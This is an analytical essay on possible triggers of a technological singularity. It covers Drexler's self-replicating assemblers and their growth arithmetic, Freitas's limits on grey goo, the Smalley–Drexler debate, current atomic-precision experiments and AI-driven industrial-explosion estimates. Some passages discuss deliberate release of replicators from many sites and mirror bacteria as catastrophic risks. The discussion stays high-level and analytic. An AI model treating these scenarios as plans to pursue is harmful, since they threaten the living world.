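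Teams might matter more after that point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes cooperation among many human-level agents as a plausible route to superintelligence, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. It leaves open whether copies of one model would gain much from working together. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they would lack the advantage that doctors and AI models gain from making different mistakes.

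Evans and colleagues think the next intelligence explosion will resemble a growing city more than a single giant mind, and they cite Vinge's 1993 paper as an example of the single-mind view. Vinge was closer to their view than that citation suggests. His 1993 paper included networks among the possible triggers of the singularity, and in 2010 he compared the singularity to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of animals appeared within a geologically short time.

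Even so, a successful team of agents would mainly be an example of the AI trigger, because the intelligence that the network combines would come from models, not from people as in Vinge's group mind. The network would be a separate trigger only if connecting the same agents in a better way produced a large and general gain. Kim and colleagues found a large gain on one of their six tasks.

Replacing the people in a network with AI agents removes the limit that Vinge saw in 2010, but also his main reason for welcoming group minds. In 2012 he thought people plus the internet had a good chance of becoming superhuman before anything else did, and could then guide the other developments safely. A network of AI agents could grow much larger and improve much faster than a network of people, but people might not be able to guide it.

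## Runaway nanotechnology

Every trigger on Vinge's lists works by producing a mind, whereas runaway nanotechnology, which other writers added, would work through machines that copy themselves. A tiny machine would build another like itself, both would build more, and within days there would be enough to change the planet. The idea comes from K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), and people use it to describe two very different events. One is "grey goo", an accident in which self-copying machines consume the living world. The other is a deliberate boom in which people use machines that build machines to make almost anything cheaply and in huge quantities.

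Only the boom resembles a break in technological progress, because grey goo would copy a single design until it ran out of raw material, without producing any new technology.

### Assemblers and replicators

Chemists usually mix enormous numbers of molecules in a flask and rely on random collisions to bring the right ones together. Drexler's assembler would work more like a factory robot. It would hold a reactive molecule at the end of an arm, press it against a chosen spot on an unfinished object, let the two bond, and then fetch the next molecule.

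Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote at length Drexler's description of an assembler. The assembler is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. It contains around a million atoms, enough for as many as ten thousand moving parts. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, and conveyors bring in molecules. In a passage that *Nanomedicine, Volume I* quotes, Drexler wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

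One assembler would be almost useless for making anything large. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build it. Zyvex Labs, a company that develops tools for atomically precise manufacturing, points out that a practical system would need billions of assembler parts working together. To produce that many, Drexler proposed having the machines build one another.

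An assembler cannot copy itself without materials, energy and instructions. A replicator contains everything needed to make another: several arms, machinery for processing chemicals, a tape that describes all the parts, and a device to read it. It also copies the tape, much as a cell copies its DNA before dividing.

### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler estimated the copying time in three steps:

1. Each arm adds about a million atoms and a simple computer adds about 100 million. The total comes to less than 150 million, which he raised to a billion to be safe.
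2. Some enzymes process almost a million molecules per second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm could move about fifty million times as often. He therefore assumed a million atoms per second, which for a human arm would be like moving once a minute.
3. A billion atoms at a million per second take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Some bacteria divide about as quickly.

Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. Every copy also makes copies, so the number of machines doubles in each period and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. If only the original machine made copies, it would make 36. The masses in the table are based on the assumption that the machines consist mostly of carbon.

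| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 18 | 262,144 | 5 billionths of a gram |
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 15 hours | 54 | 18 million billion | 360 grams |
| 20 hours | 72 | 4.7 billion trillion | 94 tonnes |

After ten hours, the 69 billion replicators would amount to a speck of dust. Ten hours later, they would outweigh a dozen elephants. Drexler added that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals in the bottle had not run out long before.

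The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a replicator can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, a figure that Drexler inferred from the size of the arm and that nobody has measured. The second is that the trillionth replicator can get materials as easily as the first.

### What would slow the copying

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out what would happen without the second assumption. He used "ecophagy" to mean eating the environment. He began with a smaller and faster machine than Drexler's, with 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds. If supplies were perfect everywhere, its descendants could convert the carbon in all living things into replicators in about 7,600 seconds, a little over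 two hours.

A shortage of raw materials would slow replicators down. Living things contain plenty of carbon but little sulfur, which makes up 0.2% of the human body and 4% to 8% of the nanomachines that engineers had designed on paper. A replicator with that composition would have to process up to 41 times its normal amount of food to find enough sulfur. At that upper limit, the 17 minutes that Drexler allowed for each copy would become more than 11 hours. A clever designer could reduce this problem by choosing other elements.

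How quickly replicators could cover the Earth also depends on how far they have to travel. Drifting on the wind at 10 meters per second, they would need about a month from a single starting point, but only six hours from ten thousand evenly spaced points. An accident would presumably start in one place, but an attacker could release replicators in many.

Replicators also need energy, and ordinary rock contains far too little usable energy to power them. This rules out the popular version of the story in which they consume the whole planet. Living matter supplies both carbon and fuel, so forests and soil would be at greater risk than mountains.

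Waste heat has the largest effect on the curve. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 million joules, a typical figure for carbon-rich structures if nobody designs the process to save energy. The Earth can lose extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. His figures lead to the following calculation:

1. A surface 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ extra watts.
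2. At 100 million joules per kilogram, that allows about 100 million kilograms of new replicators per second.
3. All living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it takes about 50 million seconds, or 19 months. Freitas rounds this to 20.

Heat would not limit growth at first. A replicator with a copying time of 100 seconds could double about 92 times in roughly two and a half hours. Its descendants would then weigh about ten million tonnes, or two millionths of all living matter. From that point they could add only a fixed mass each second without exceeding 4°C of warming, so growth would become linear. The remaining 19 doublings would take 19 months.

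The 20-month figure has become the paper's best-known result, but it is not a physical minimum. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice it immediately, and replicators would have no reason to stay below it unless someone had designed them to hide. By his figures, the last doubling would take about 12 days if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water. It could take about 17 minutes if they also wasted a thousand times less energy. Drexler considered this possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design nearly that efficient. Heat therefore makes a runaway conspicuous and probably much slower, but not impossible.

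### Dust, rock and deliberate attacks

Freitas also considered replicators that would not start by consuming living matter. Some might grow on bare rock, using sunlight for energy. They would need at least 2.6 years to equal the mass of life on land, and by then they would have converted the top centimeter of every continent. Others might multiply on the seabed, where he expected their heat to make them detectable early.

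The fastest case is "gray dust", which floats in the air and builds itself from carbon dioxide, water vapor and nitrogen. It could block nearly all sunlight two days after starting from a single particle. If people noticed it only when it had dimmed the sun by 1%, they would have about three and a half hours to respond. Freitas suggested looking for the particles themselves, which at best might reveal the dust at a hundred-millionth of its final mass. At the same rate of growth, that would give people about 14 hours.

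His conclusion that every case he examined allowed early detection is therefore true but less reassuring than it sounds, because detection helps only if someone can act on it, and his defenses require nanotechnology as advanced as the threat. To remove the dust, he proposed releasing flying nanorobots from a million sites. Together they would carry a net of carbon fibers around the world and sweep the atmosphere in a day. A world whose first replicators had just escaped would probably not have such a fleet ready.

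Nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, which is the better reason for reassurance. Drexler had warned in 1986 that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident", but Freitas thought this highly unlikely, because a machine that can digest every kind of living thing would take long, deliberate effort to design. He was more concerned about attackers, who could let replicators multiply quietly and then switch them from copying themselves to destroying. He recommended an immediate international ban on building artificial life from nonbiological hardware, infrared satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, and long-term research on defenses.

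### Manufacturing without free replicators

By 2004 Drexler had concluded that nobody would need free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, made the case in a paper called "Safe exponential manufacturing". Its main message, according to Drexler (2004) in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, is that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. He complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from more serious matters, including competition between countries.

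Drexler and Phoenix separated two abilities that *Engines of Creation* had combined in one machine, since a factory can make all the parts for another factory without being able to survive in the wild. They pictured a desktop device, bolted in place and supplied with purified chemicals, electricity and instructions. Its molecular tools could no more escape and multiply than a lathe could. To become grey goo, they would need to move around, find and digest food, and carry their own instructions, and each of these abilities would make them worse at manufacturing.

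Similar ideas had been proposed earlier. A replicator design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* works only in a bath of special chemicals. Freitas mentions a "broadcast architecture", in which machines carry no plans and receive instructions from a central computer. Such arrangements would prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse, since someone could still use a factory to build weapons, perhaps including free replicators.

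The word "exponential" in the title of Phoenix and Drexler's paper matters for the singularity because, if one desktop factory can make a second, their number can double again and again, as the replicators do in Drexler's bottle. If a one-kilogram factory and its copies each made their own weight every 1,000 seconds, together they would weigh a billion tonnes after about 11 hours.

A shortage of energy would stop this boom long before then. At 100 million joules per kilogram, the last of those doublings would use about 2,500 times as much power as all of humanity does today. Even with the world's entire present energy supply, the factories could make only about six billion tonnes of goods a year, roughly three times the world's output of steel. Ordinary steel takes about a fifth as much energy per kilogram, so for many bulky products the new factories might not even be cheaper.

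Computer chips, however, weigh very little, and chip makers already use far more than 100 million joules to produce a kilogram of them. A molecular factory could perhaps make computers in very large numbers before it ran short of energy, although people would still need power to run them.

The boom's effect on technological progress would depend on how people used the products. Copying factories increases the quantity of goods but does not improve their design. If everything became ten times cheaper and research continued at its old pace, the world would be much richer after a one-time gain of the kind Hanson describes. Progress would keep accelerating only if the products sped up research, for example by providing more computers or faster experiments. It is also unclear whether people could design such factories without superhuman help.

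### Smalley's fingers

All of this assumes that assemblers are possible. The best-known critic of that assumption was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, he argued that Drexler's robots would never arrive. Hal Finney (2001) posted long excerpts from the article to an email list. Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed with three further letters in December 2003. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

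Smalley's first objection was that an assembler's fingers would be too fat. A chemical bond depends on the exact position of every atom nearby, so he thought a machine would have to control all those atoms at once, with a separate arm for each. The arms would also be made of atoms, so they could not all fit into a space about a billionth of a meter across.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. When two molecules meet, most of their atoms stay attached to their neighbors, so a machine only has to position each molecule as a whole. Freitas and Merkle added that many reactions involve just two partners, one of which can sit on a surface while a single tip moves the other. They cited an experiment in which Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee made a bond this way with a scanning tunneling microscope, which uses a very sharp tip to image and move atoms.

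Smalley also thought the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom might cling to the arm instead of going where it belongs. This would certainly happen with some combinations of tool and material, but Freitas and Merkle replied that a few unworkable reactions do not make all reactions unworkable. Their counterexample was the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell. It positions amino acids one at a time, in an exact order, and releases them without difficulty.

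Drexler had made the same comparison in his open letter, and Smalley's reply focused on it. Smalley accepted that an assembler using something like enzymes or ribosomes could do precise chemistry, but he thought it would need water and so could never make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. He asked Drexler to explain the "new chemistry" that an assembler working without water would use.

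Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms in a vacuum would replace the water and random motion of a cell, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment. He expected a million or more steps per second, as reliable as switching in a computer. He noted that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he wrote in June 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

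Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". The atoms have to follow a particular path as old bonds break and new ones form, and an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot guide them all along it. Drexler had said that engineers could choose other conditions or another product if a reaction went wrong. Smalley suspected that the list of reactions that would work reliably was "a very, very short list".

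He then accused Drexler of frightening children. Nearly half of the 30 school essays he had recently read assumed that self-replicating nanorobots were possible, and most of the students who wrote them were deeply worried. Their worry may have been a good reason to speak out, but it doesn't affect whether such robots are chemically possible.

Drexler won the argument about fingers and mostly won the one about water, but neither man settled the argument about the list. Drexler's evidence was theoretical, mainly from his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, thought that little in the book was likely to be very wrong. But a calculation that a reaction should work is weaker evidence than a machine that performs it a billion times, and Smalley could doubt that anyone knew how to build such a machine without proving that all of them were impossible.

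### What the official reviews found

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology in 2003. Many participants at an early workshop thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (July 2004), was more cautious. It found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. It advised regulators to concentrate on an existing danger, the possible toxicity of tiny manufactured particles.

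A lack of published evidence is a good reason for a regulator to focus on other risks, but it is little guide to what might be possible in fifty years. The American review, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), addressed that question more directly. Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without outside direction, could be used for manufacturing. *A Matter of Size* found that it could, for materials and simple devices, and then considered systems like Drexler's.

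Errors were one of the committee's main concerns. Even if each step nearly always succeeds, the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps. If an arm misplaces one atom in a million, a machine with a billion atoms contains about a thousand mistakes. With one error in a billion, about 37% of the machines would be perfect. Cells and factories check parts and discard bad ones, which simple self-assembly cannot do.

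The committee found no physical law that Drexler's designs would break, but it concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, or their speed, error rates and efficiency. It compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which was sound in theory but described devices that nobody could yet build. The tools for making Drexler's structures did not exist, and a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed this, although some supporters may have hoped for more.

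It also roughly forecast that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, industry would be working at the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046. The wires in ordinary chips were about 90 nanometers wide at the time of the forecast, so four halvings would have made them less than 6 nanometers wide by now. The narrowest wires in today's most advanced chips are roughly twice that width, so the industry is about one halving behind.

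### Hard machines and soft ones

The British physicist Richard Jones (2008) raised a different objection in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, which appeared alongside Vinge's article on the signs of the singularity in IEEE Spectrum's special issue on the subject. Jones accepted that nanoscale machines are possible, since every cell is full of them, but doubted that they would resemble the gears and bearings of ordinary engineering.

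At the scale of molecules, heat constantly shakes every part, surfaces stick to one another, and water acts like a thick syrup. The surfaces of diamond parts a few atoms thick might rearrange, and friction between the parts might produce too much heat. A rigid machine would also need to keep out stray molecules while letting in the ones it uses. Jones concluded that such machines might work only in a narrow range of conditions. If they needed extreme cold and a vacuum, they would have almost no economic importance.

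The machines in cells are soft and make use of the shaking and stickiness, for example by letting random motion bring parts together and then holding on to the right ones. Jones therefore expected useful nanorobots to be "more bio than bot". This would make both kinds of runaway less dramatic. Soft replicators would face heat, food shortages and natural enemies, as bacteria do, and soft factories would be poorly suited to making steel or computer chips.

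Jones's objections are weakest against Drexler's later proposal, because a sealed factory can provide its own vacuum and cooling. They are strongest against a robot that has to work inside the body or consume a forest. Grey goo would need hard machines to work in such surroundings, where Jones thought they would fail.

### What exists now

Freitas and Merkle suggested in 2004 that the first molecular assembler might appear between 2015 and 2019. They got this range by adding 45 years, the time between the first hand-operated replicator made of blocks and the first automatic one, to the dates of early experiments in which biologists reassembled amoebas from parts. Nobody has built an assembler, but researchers have separately achieved several of the things it would have to do.

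The table gives approximate sizes and speeds.

| System | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's proposed replicator | 1 billion atoms | 1 million atoms per second, one copy in 17 minutes |
| Atomic memory, Delft, 2016 | 8,000 bits | 10 seconds per bit |
| Atoms held by lasers, China, 2025 | 2,024 atoms | 60 milliseconds for the whole pattern |
| Artificial peptide builder, Manchester, 2013 | 3 amino acids added | 12 hours for each |
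| Natural ribosome | Hundreds of amino acids added | 20 per second |
| Self-copying DNA robot, New York, 2023 | 100 nanometers | One step per cycle of heat and light |
| Self-copying RNA, Cambridge, 2026 | 45 units | 0.2% yield in 72 days |
| Bacterium with a minimal genome | 400 nanometers | One division in just under 2 hours |

Scanning microscopes come closest to Drexler's picture of an arm placing atoms. Researchers at Delft University of Technology stored about a kilobyte of data by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms on copper, at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At ten seconds per move, placing the billion atoms of a single replicator would take more than 300 years. The researchers also worked only in a flat layer, with atoms that are easier to move than those in diamond.

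Stronger bonds are possible in silicon. By 2006, Australian researchers could insert single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. In 2025, the Sydney company Silicon Quantum Computing described a working quantum processor built around nine such atoms. The processor is a real product of atomic precision, but it took decades of work, and the method adds only one kind of atom to one kind of crystal.

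Smalley's short list has also grown a little. In 2025 researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, used specially designed molecules on a silicon surface to repeatedly and reliably pull single hydrogen atoms off the tip of a microscope. Removing hydrogen is one of the basic steps in Freitas and Merkle's proposed schemes for building diamond. A general assembler would need to perform many such reactions in sequence with almost no mistakes.

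The Chinese experiment with lasers is by far the fastest. An AI program calculated how to move more than two thousand rubidium atoms into a chosen pattern at once, equivalent to about 34,000 atoms per second. This is within a factor of 30 of Drexler's figure. The method is useful for quantum computers, but the atoms float in a vacuum, thousands of times farther apart than atoms in a solid, and scatter when the lasers switch off, so it builds no lasting structure.

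Machines that use DNA can already copy themselves, in a limited sense. The New York University robot picks up pieces of DNA, folds them into position and joins them, and the things it can make include more robots. An earlier system from the same laboratory multiplied small DNA rafts exponentially, about seven-million-fold in 24 cycles, which means nearly every raft produced another in each cycle. But the researchers supplied every part ready-made and drove each step by changing the temperature and switching on ultraviolet light, so the robots would do nothing outside the test tube.

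The self-copying RNA is simpler and more independent. Researchers at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology found a strand only 45 units long that can build its mirror-like partner strand and, from that partner, a copy of itself. It has not yet done both in one cycle, and it needs prepared building blocks and salty ice. Its yield of 0.2% in 72 days is too low for runaway copying.

Bacteria remain the only molecular replicators that find their own food. Biologists have chemically synthesized a bacterium's whole genome and cut it to fewer than 500 genes, but they had to put it into an existing cell for it to work. Bacteria double at about the speed Drexler imagined, yet they have not turned the world to dust in over three billion years, because food runs out and other organisms eat them.

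That last protection might fail against mirror bacteria, artificial organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* warned researchers not to create them, which they thought would take at least ten years. Viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many immune systems might not recognize them, so they might spread almost unchecked through soil, water and living bodies. Mirror bacteria are the closest realistic counterpart to the "tough omnivorous" bacteria in Drexler's warning, although they could live only on foods they could digest.

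Bacteria would be useless for a manufacturing boom because they cannot build computers or solar panels. The boom would need a general builder that can make all its own parts, though it would not have to survive in the wild. Laboratory systems are far from combining general building with self-copying. The microscopes that place atoms most precisely depend on pumps, electronics and sharpened tips that they cannot make, and self-copying DNA robots can build only with DNA and whatever chemists have attached to it.

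## Whether the triggers depend on one another

One trigger could bring about another. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, for example, but a superhuman AI might be able to design one quickly. Several triggers could also fail together if they need the same breakthrough and it never comes. Vinge was confident in the singularity partly because he saw several routes to it, so it matters how independent those routes are.

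### The argument from breadth

In 1993 Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, networks, links between people and computers, and biology. He called this variety "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". If one line of research failed, another might succeed.

If each of the four routes has a 30% chance of success and none affects the others, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 76%.

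Now suppose that all four routes need the same advance, such as much better computers, and that this advance has only a 50% chance. The chance of a singularity then cannot exceed 50%, however many routes there are. If each route keeps its overall chance of 30%, it must have a 60% chance when computers do improve, and the chance of a singularity is 49%.

Vinge's account resembles the example with a shared advance. He wrote that the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and he based his thirty-year forecast mostly on its steady improvement. If biology, the only route that doesn't depend largely on hardware, has an independent 30% chance, the total rises to 63%. But enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up. If that cuts biology's chance of succeeding by 2030 to 5%, the total falls to 49%.

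Routes that share a condition also all become more likely when that condition is met. In the example where all four routes need better computers, learning that computers had improved would raise the chance of a singularity from 49% to 97%. Computers have improved enormously since 1993, so this dependence no longer weakens Vinge's argument much.

### Software as a shared weakness

Better hardware is useful only if people can write software for it. In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which they never learn to, and the trouble spreads:

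1. Large software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them.
2. Nobody can make good use of faster computers, so demand for them falls.
3. Chip makers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though physics may still allow better chips.
4. Research on new materials stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers.
5. AI never arrives, and neither do advances that would need something like AI "for their greatest success", such as general assemblers.

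Success or failure in software can spread to other fields, and so far success has spread. AI companies found that they could train large neural networks instead of writing out every rule, and demand for those networks now helps pay for better chips.

But a route that AI makes possible adds little to the argument from breadth. If AI leads to much better brain implants, they raise the chance of a singularity only when AI itself stops short of superhuman intelligence.

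### Nanotechnology without superintelligence

In 1998 Bostrom thought it was an open question whether superintelligence or nanotechnology would come first, but expected either to lead fairly soon to the other. He reasoned that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would lead to superintelligence less directly, by providing computers more powerful than a human brain. Researchers could then develop AI on them with methods such as neural networks, perhaps within a few years. If that proved too hard, they might copy outstanding human brains into the computers and run the copies faster than the originals. If neither method worked, the singularity would be delayed.

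Nanotechnology is now much less important as a route to AI, because ordinary chip factories have supplied the computers AI needed. But a superintelligence that could design assemblers would still be as important as Bostrom thought.

He also considered what would happen if only one of the two technologies appeared. With nanotechnology alone, he expected very fast progress by the standards of 1998, but he did not expect a singularity, because complex machines and medical instruments would be so difficult to design. It would probably take several years before most things were made with nanotechnology. With superintelligence alone, there might still be a singularity. The most extreme changes, such as rebuilding the Earth as one huge computer within days, would not happen, but much else about the world might change very quickly.

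Vinge agreed that nanotechnology alone would not lead to a singularity, but his forecast was gloomier. He thought tools and design problems would become so complex that "progress as a whole would level off", as in Stent's golden age. The two forecasts are compatible if progress is fast at first, while engineers work through the easier designs, and slows later. Neither man estimated how long the fast period would last.

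### Automated design

An assembler would build only what its instructions describe, so somebody would have to design the product. Even a gram of diamond has too many atoms for anyone to choose a place for each one, so engineers would have to build large objects from many copies of a few parts. Chip designers already work like this. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its engineers described what the circuits should do while software worked out most of the layout.

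In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected this kind of software to remove the bottleneck. He distinguished "technical AI", which deals with the physical world, from "social AI", which deals with people. Engineering needs only the technical kind. One of his examples was Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed a winning fleet for a war game and invented a new component for chips. He thought that once assemblers could build much faster computers, design programs would run about a million times faster than human thought, and many fields would soon reach the limits set by natural law.

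Drexler and Vinge disagree less than this suggests. A program that can do all engineering is certainly "something like AI", so Drexler's nanotechnology also depends on AI for its full effect. But the nanotechnology does not require a mind that surpasses people in every respect, so if Drexler is right, a huge leap in technology could come without meeting Vinge's 2007 definition of the singularity.

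Protein research gives Drexler some support. AI programs that can do little else now predict the shapes of proteins, and others design new proteins to order. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a recent piece from If Anyone Builds It, argues that we should expect smarter-than-human AI to explore nanotechnology, and uses natural proteins to show what small machines can do. Kinesin, for example, carries cargo through nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. But protein designers have a working manufacturing system and many examples to learn from, because evolution produced both. Designers of diamond machinery have neither, and would first need experiments to find out which reactions work.

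### Robots before assemblers

AI might transform manufacturing before anyone builds an assembler. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling their number about once a year.
3. Nanotechnology follows, with tiny machines that eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

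Davidson and Hadshar treat nanotechnology as the last stage of a boom that AI starts, which fits Vinge's view that assemblers would depend on AI. The earlier stages of the boom don't require assemblers.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimates of the second stage. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts from US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces human labor with robots and computers, then uses a method from von Neumann to calculate the fastest the industries could grow if they reinvested everything they made.

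If robots did the work, the economy would double about once a year. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and extra factories would be useless without workers to run them. Robots would supply that labor cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds that the economy would still double in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories kept their present hours.

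The calculation assumes no new technology beyond AI and robots that can replace people, and the AI only has to match human workers. An industrial explosion could therefore happen without superhuman minds, though Vinge would presumably call it only a glut of riches.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if factories use methods better suited to robots. These factories would not need offices or driver's cabs, and they could use some production methods from as early as 1947, which needed more workers but less machinery. Their machines would not have to last long. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so for most of that time the machine's output would be a negligible share of the economy. In 1998 Vinge predicted an era of "throw-away" infrastructure for a related reason, that new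 technology would be so much better and so easy to install.

Delays limit how much these improvements help. Suppose a group of factories produces new equipment worth as much as itself every year and reinvests it all. If the equipment starts work immediately, the group doubles in 8.3 months, but if installation takes six months, doubling takes 11.8 months. Making the factories twice as productive would halve the first doubling time to 4.2 months but cut the second only to 7.3. This is a physical version of Ord's limit on the time around a feedback loop.

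### Energy and the speed of nanotechnology

Energy also limits how fast an economy can grow. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to replace the energy used to build it, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow much faster than this replacement time allows. Today's solar farms need roughly a year to replace the energy used to build them.

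*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes a much lighter system, with panels like plastic sheeting that last only a year and batteries made mostly from iron ore. The system could double in ten days to a month, including the factories and likely transport delays. The design relies on solar cells and batteries that nobody has yet made at large scale. Binder also says that robots and computer chips, which need long supply chains, might hold the economy back more than energy does.

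Nanotechnology would face the same physical limits. If it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, doubling would still take weeks because of the limits on its batteries and cables. Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days if nanotechnology could do everything locally. That agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate but is hundreds of times slower than Drexler's replicators, which copy themselves in 17 minutes in a bottle of ready-made chemicals. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected to treating the copying speeds of living things as a limit, since evolution may not have found the fastest design. Binder's energy calculation doesn't depend on that assumption.

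### Objections to the boom

Growth would be slower than the maximum rate in the early years, because today's economy makes too few robots and machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity production takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories.

Several readers of Binder's series doubted that chip production could double every year, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chip making would need only a fairly small share of the economy's equipment and buildings, and that expanding the industry could make up for its long lead times, but he admitted he had not studied the problem in detail. If the critics are right, slow chip production would also limit the supply of AI workers that the rest of the boom requires.

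Another reader asked who would buy so many goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. Demand could therefore support at least three doublings of output, and governments in an arms race might want many more.

Freitas and Merkle had a different reason to doubt the robot stage. They thought self-copying machines would make commercial sense only at microscopic size, because large ones would copy themselves so slowly that their products would be obsolete before there were enough factories to make them. Binder's robots seem to avoid this problem if they pay for themselves in six weeks, but a chip factory that takes years to build might not.

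Binder thinks governments would find it very hard to prevent the boom, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than the others. This argument, like Vinge's similar one about AI, is weaker if an agreement binds all the rivals. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That seems fair, since Binder starts by assuming AI that can do people's work, including controlling robots.

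If the boom began, it could also speed up AI. More factories could make more chips, easing the shortage of computing power that might otherwise stop a runaway in software. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that machines that copy themselves would greatly raise economic growth even without automated research. They find that automated research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

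### What a head start is worth

If one trigger gave its first owner control over everyone else, that owner could decide whether the other triggers appeared. In 1998 Sandberg called such an invention a "dominant technology" and doubted that either superintelligence or nanotechnology would be one. Its owner would need a weapon that nobody could stop or hide from, a lead large enough to prevent rivals from catching up, a way to detect their attempts, and a clear willingness to act even if desperate opponents struck back. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years but could not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own.

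Sandberg expected many groups to work on the same technologies and produce early versions. He also thought a small group could not get far ahead in every field, because it would lack the necessary specialists. AI weakens this argument, since a group with enough computing power could run as many artificial specialists as it needed.

Nuclear weapons also differ from robot factories in that they cannot make more of themselves. The table shows how much more a country could produce than an otherwise equal rival that started two years later, if both kept doubling at the same rate.

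| Kind of growth | Doubling time | Advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 2.3 times |
| Present methods, all output reinvested | 1 year | 4 times |
| Methods suited to robots | 4–8 months | 8–64 times |
| An economy that grew as fast as Binder's advanced solar power | 1 month | 17 million times, if resources lasted |

A fourfold advantage would be enormous in a long war, but it would not meet all of Sandberg's conditions, especially against a rival with nuclear weapons. Growth would exhaust the available resources long before it reached the last figure in the table. Covering all the land on Earth with Binder's solar panels could supply about 330 times as much power as people use today, and monthly doubling would reach that point in less than nine months. By then, a country with a two-year lead would have needed far more land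 than its own.

The country that leads in AI might not lead in industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race that follows.

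## How a break in the trend would show

The early years of a runaway might look like ordinary progress. In Ord's model of AI research, growth that ends in a runaway and growth that gradually fades are almost identical for the first two doublings. To recognize a singularity early, people would need to tell a real break in the trend from luck and from steady exponential growth.

### Luck, jumps and bends

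On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies a quantity by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line. Real measurements scatter around it. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year and a new measurement is 50% above the line, about seven months ahead of the trend. If the next measurements return to the line, the high one was probably luck. If they stay 50% above the line and climb at the old rate, progress has jumped once. If they climb more steeply than before, the growth rate has increased.

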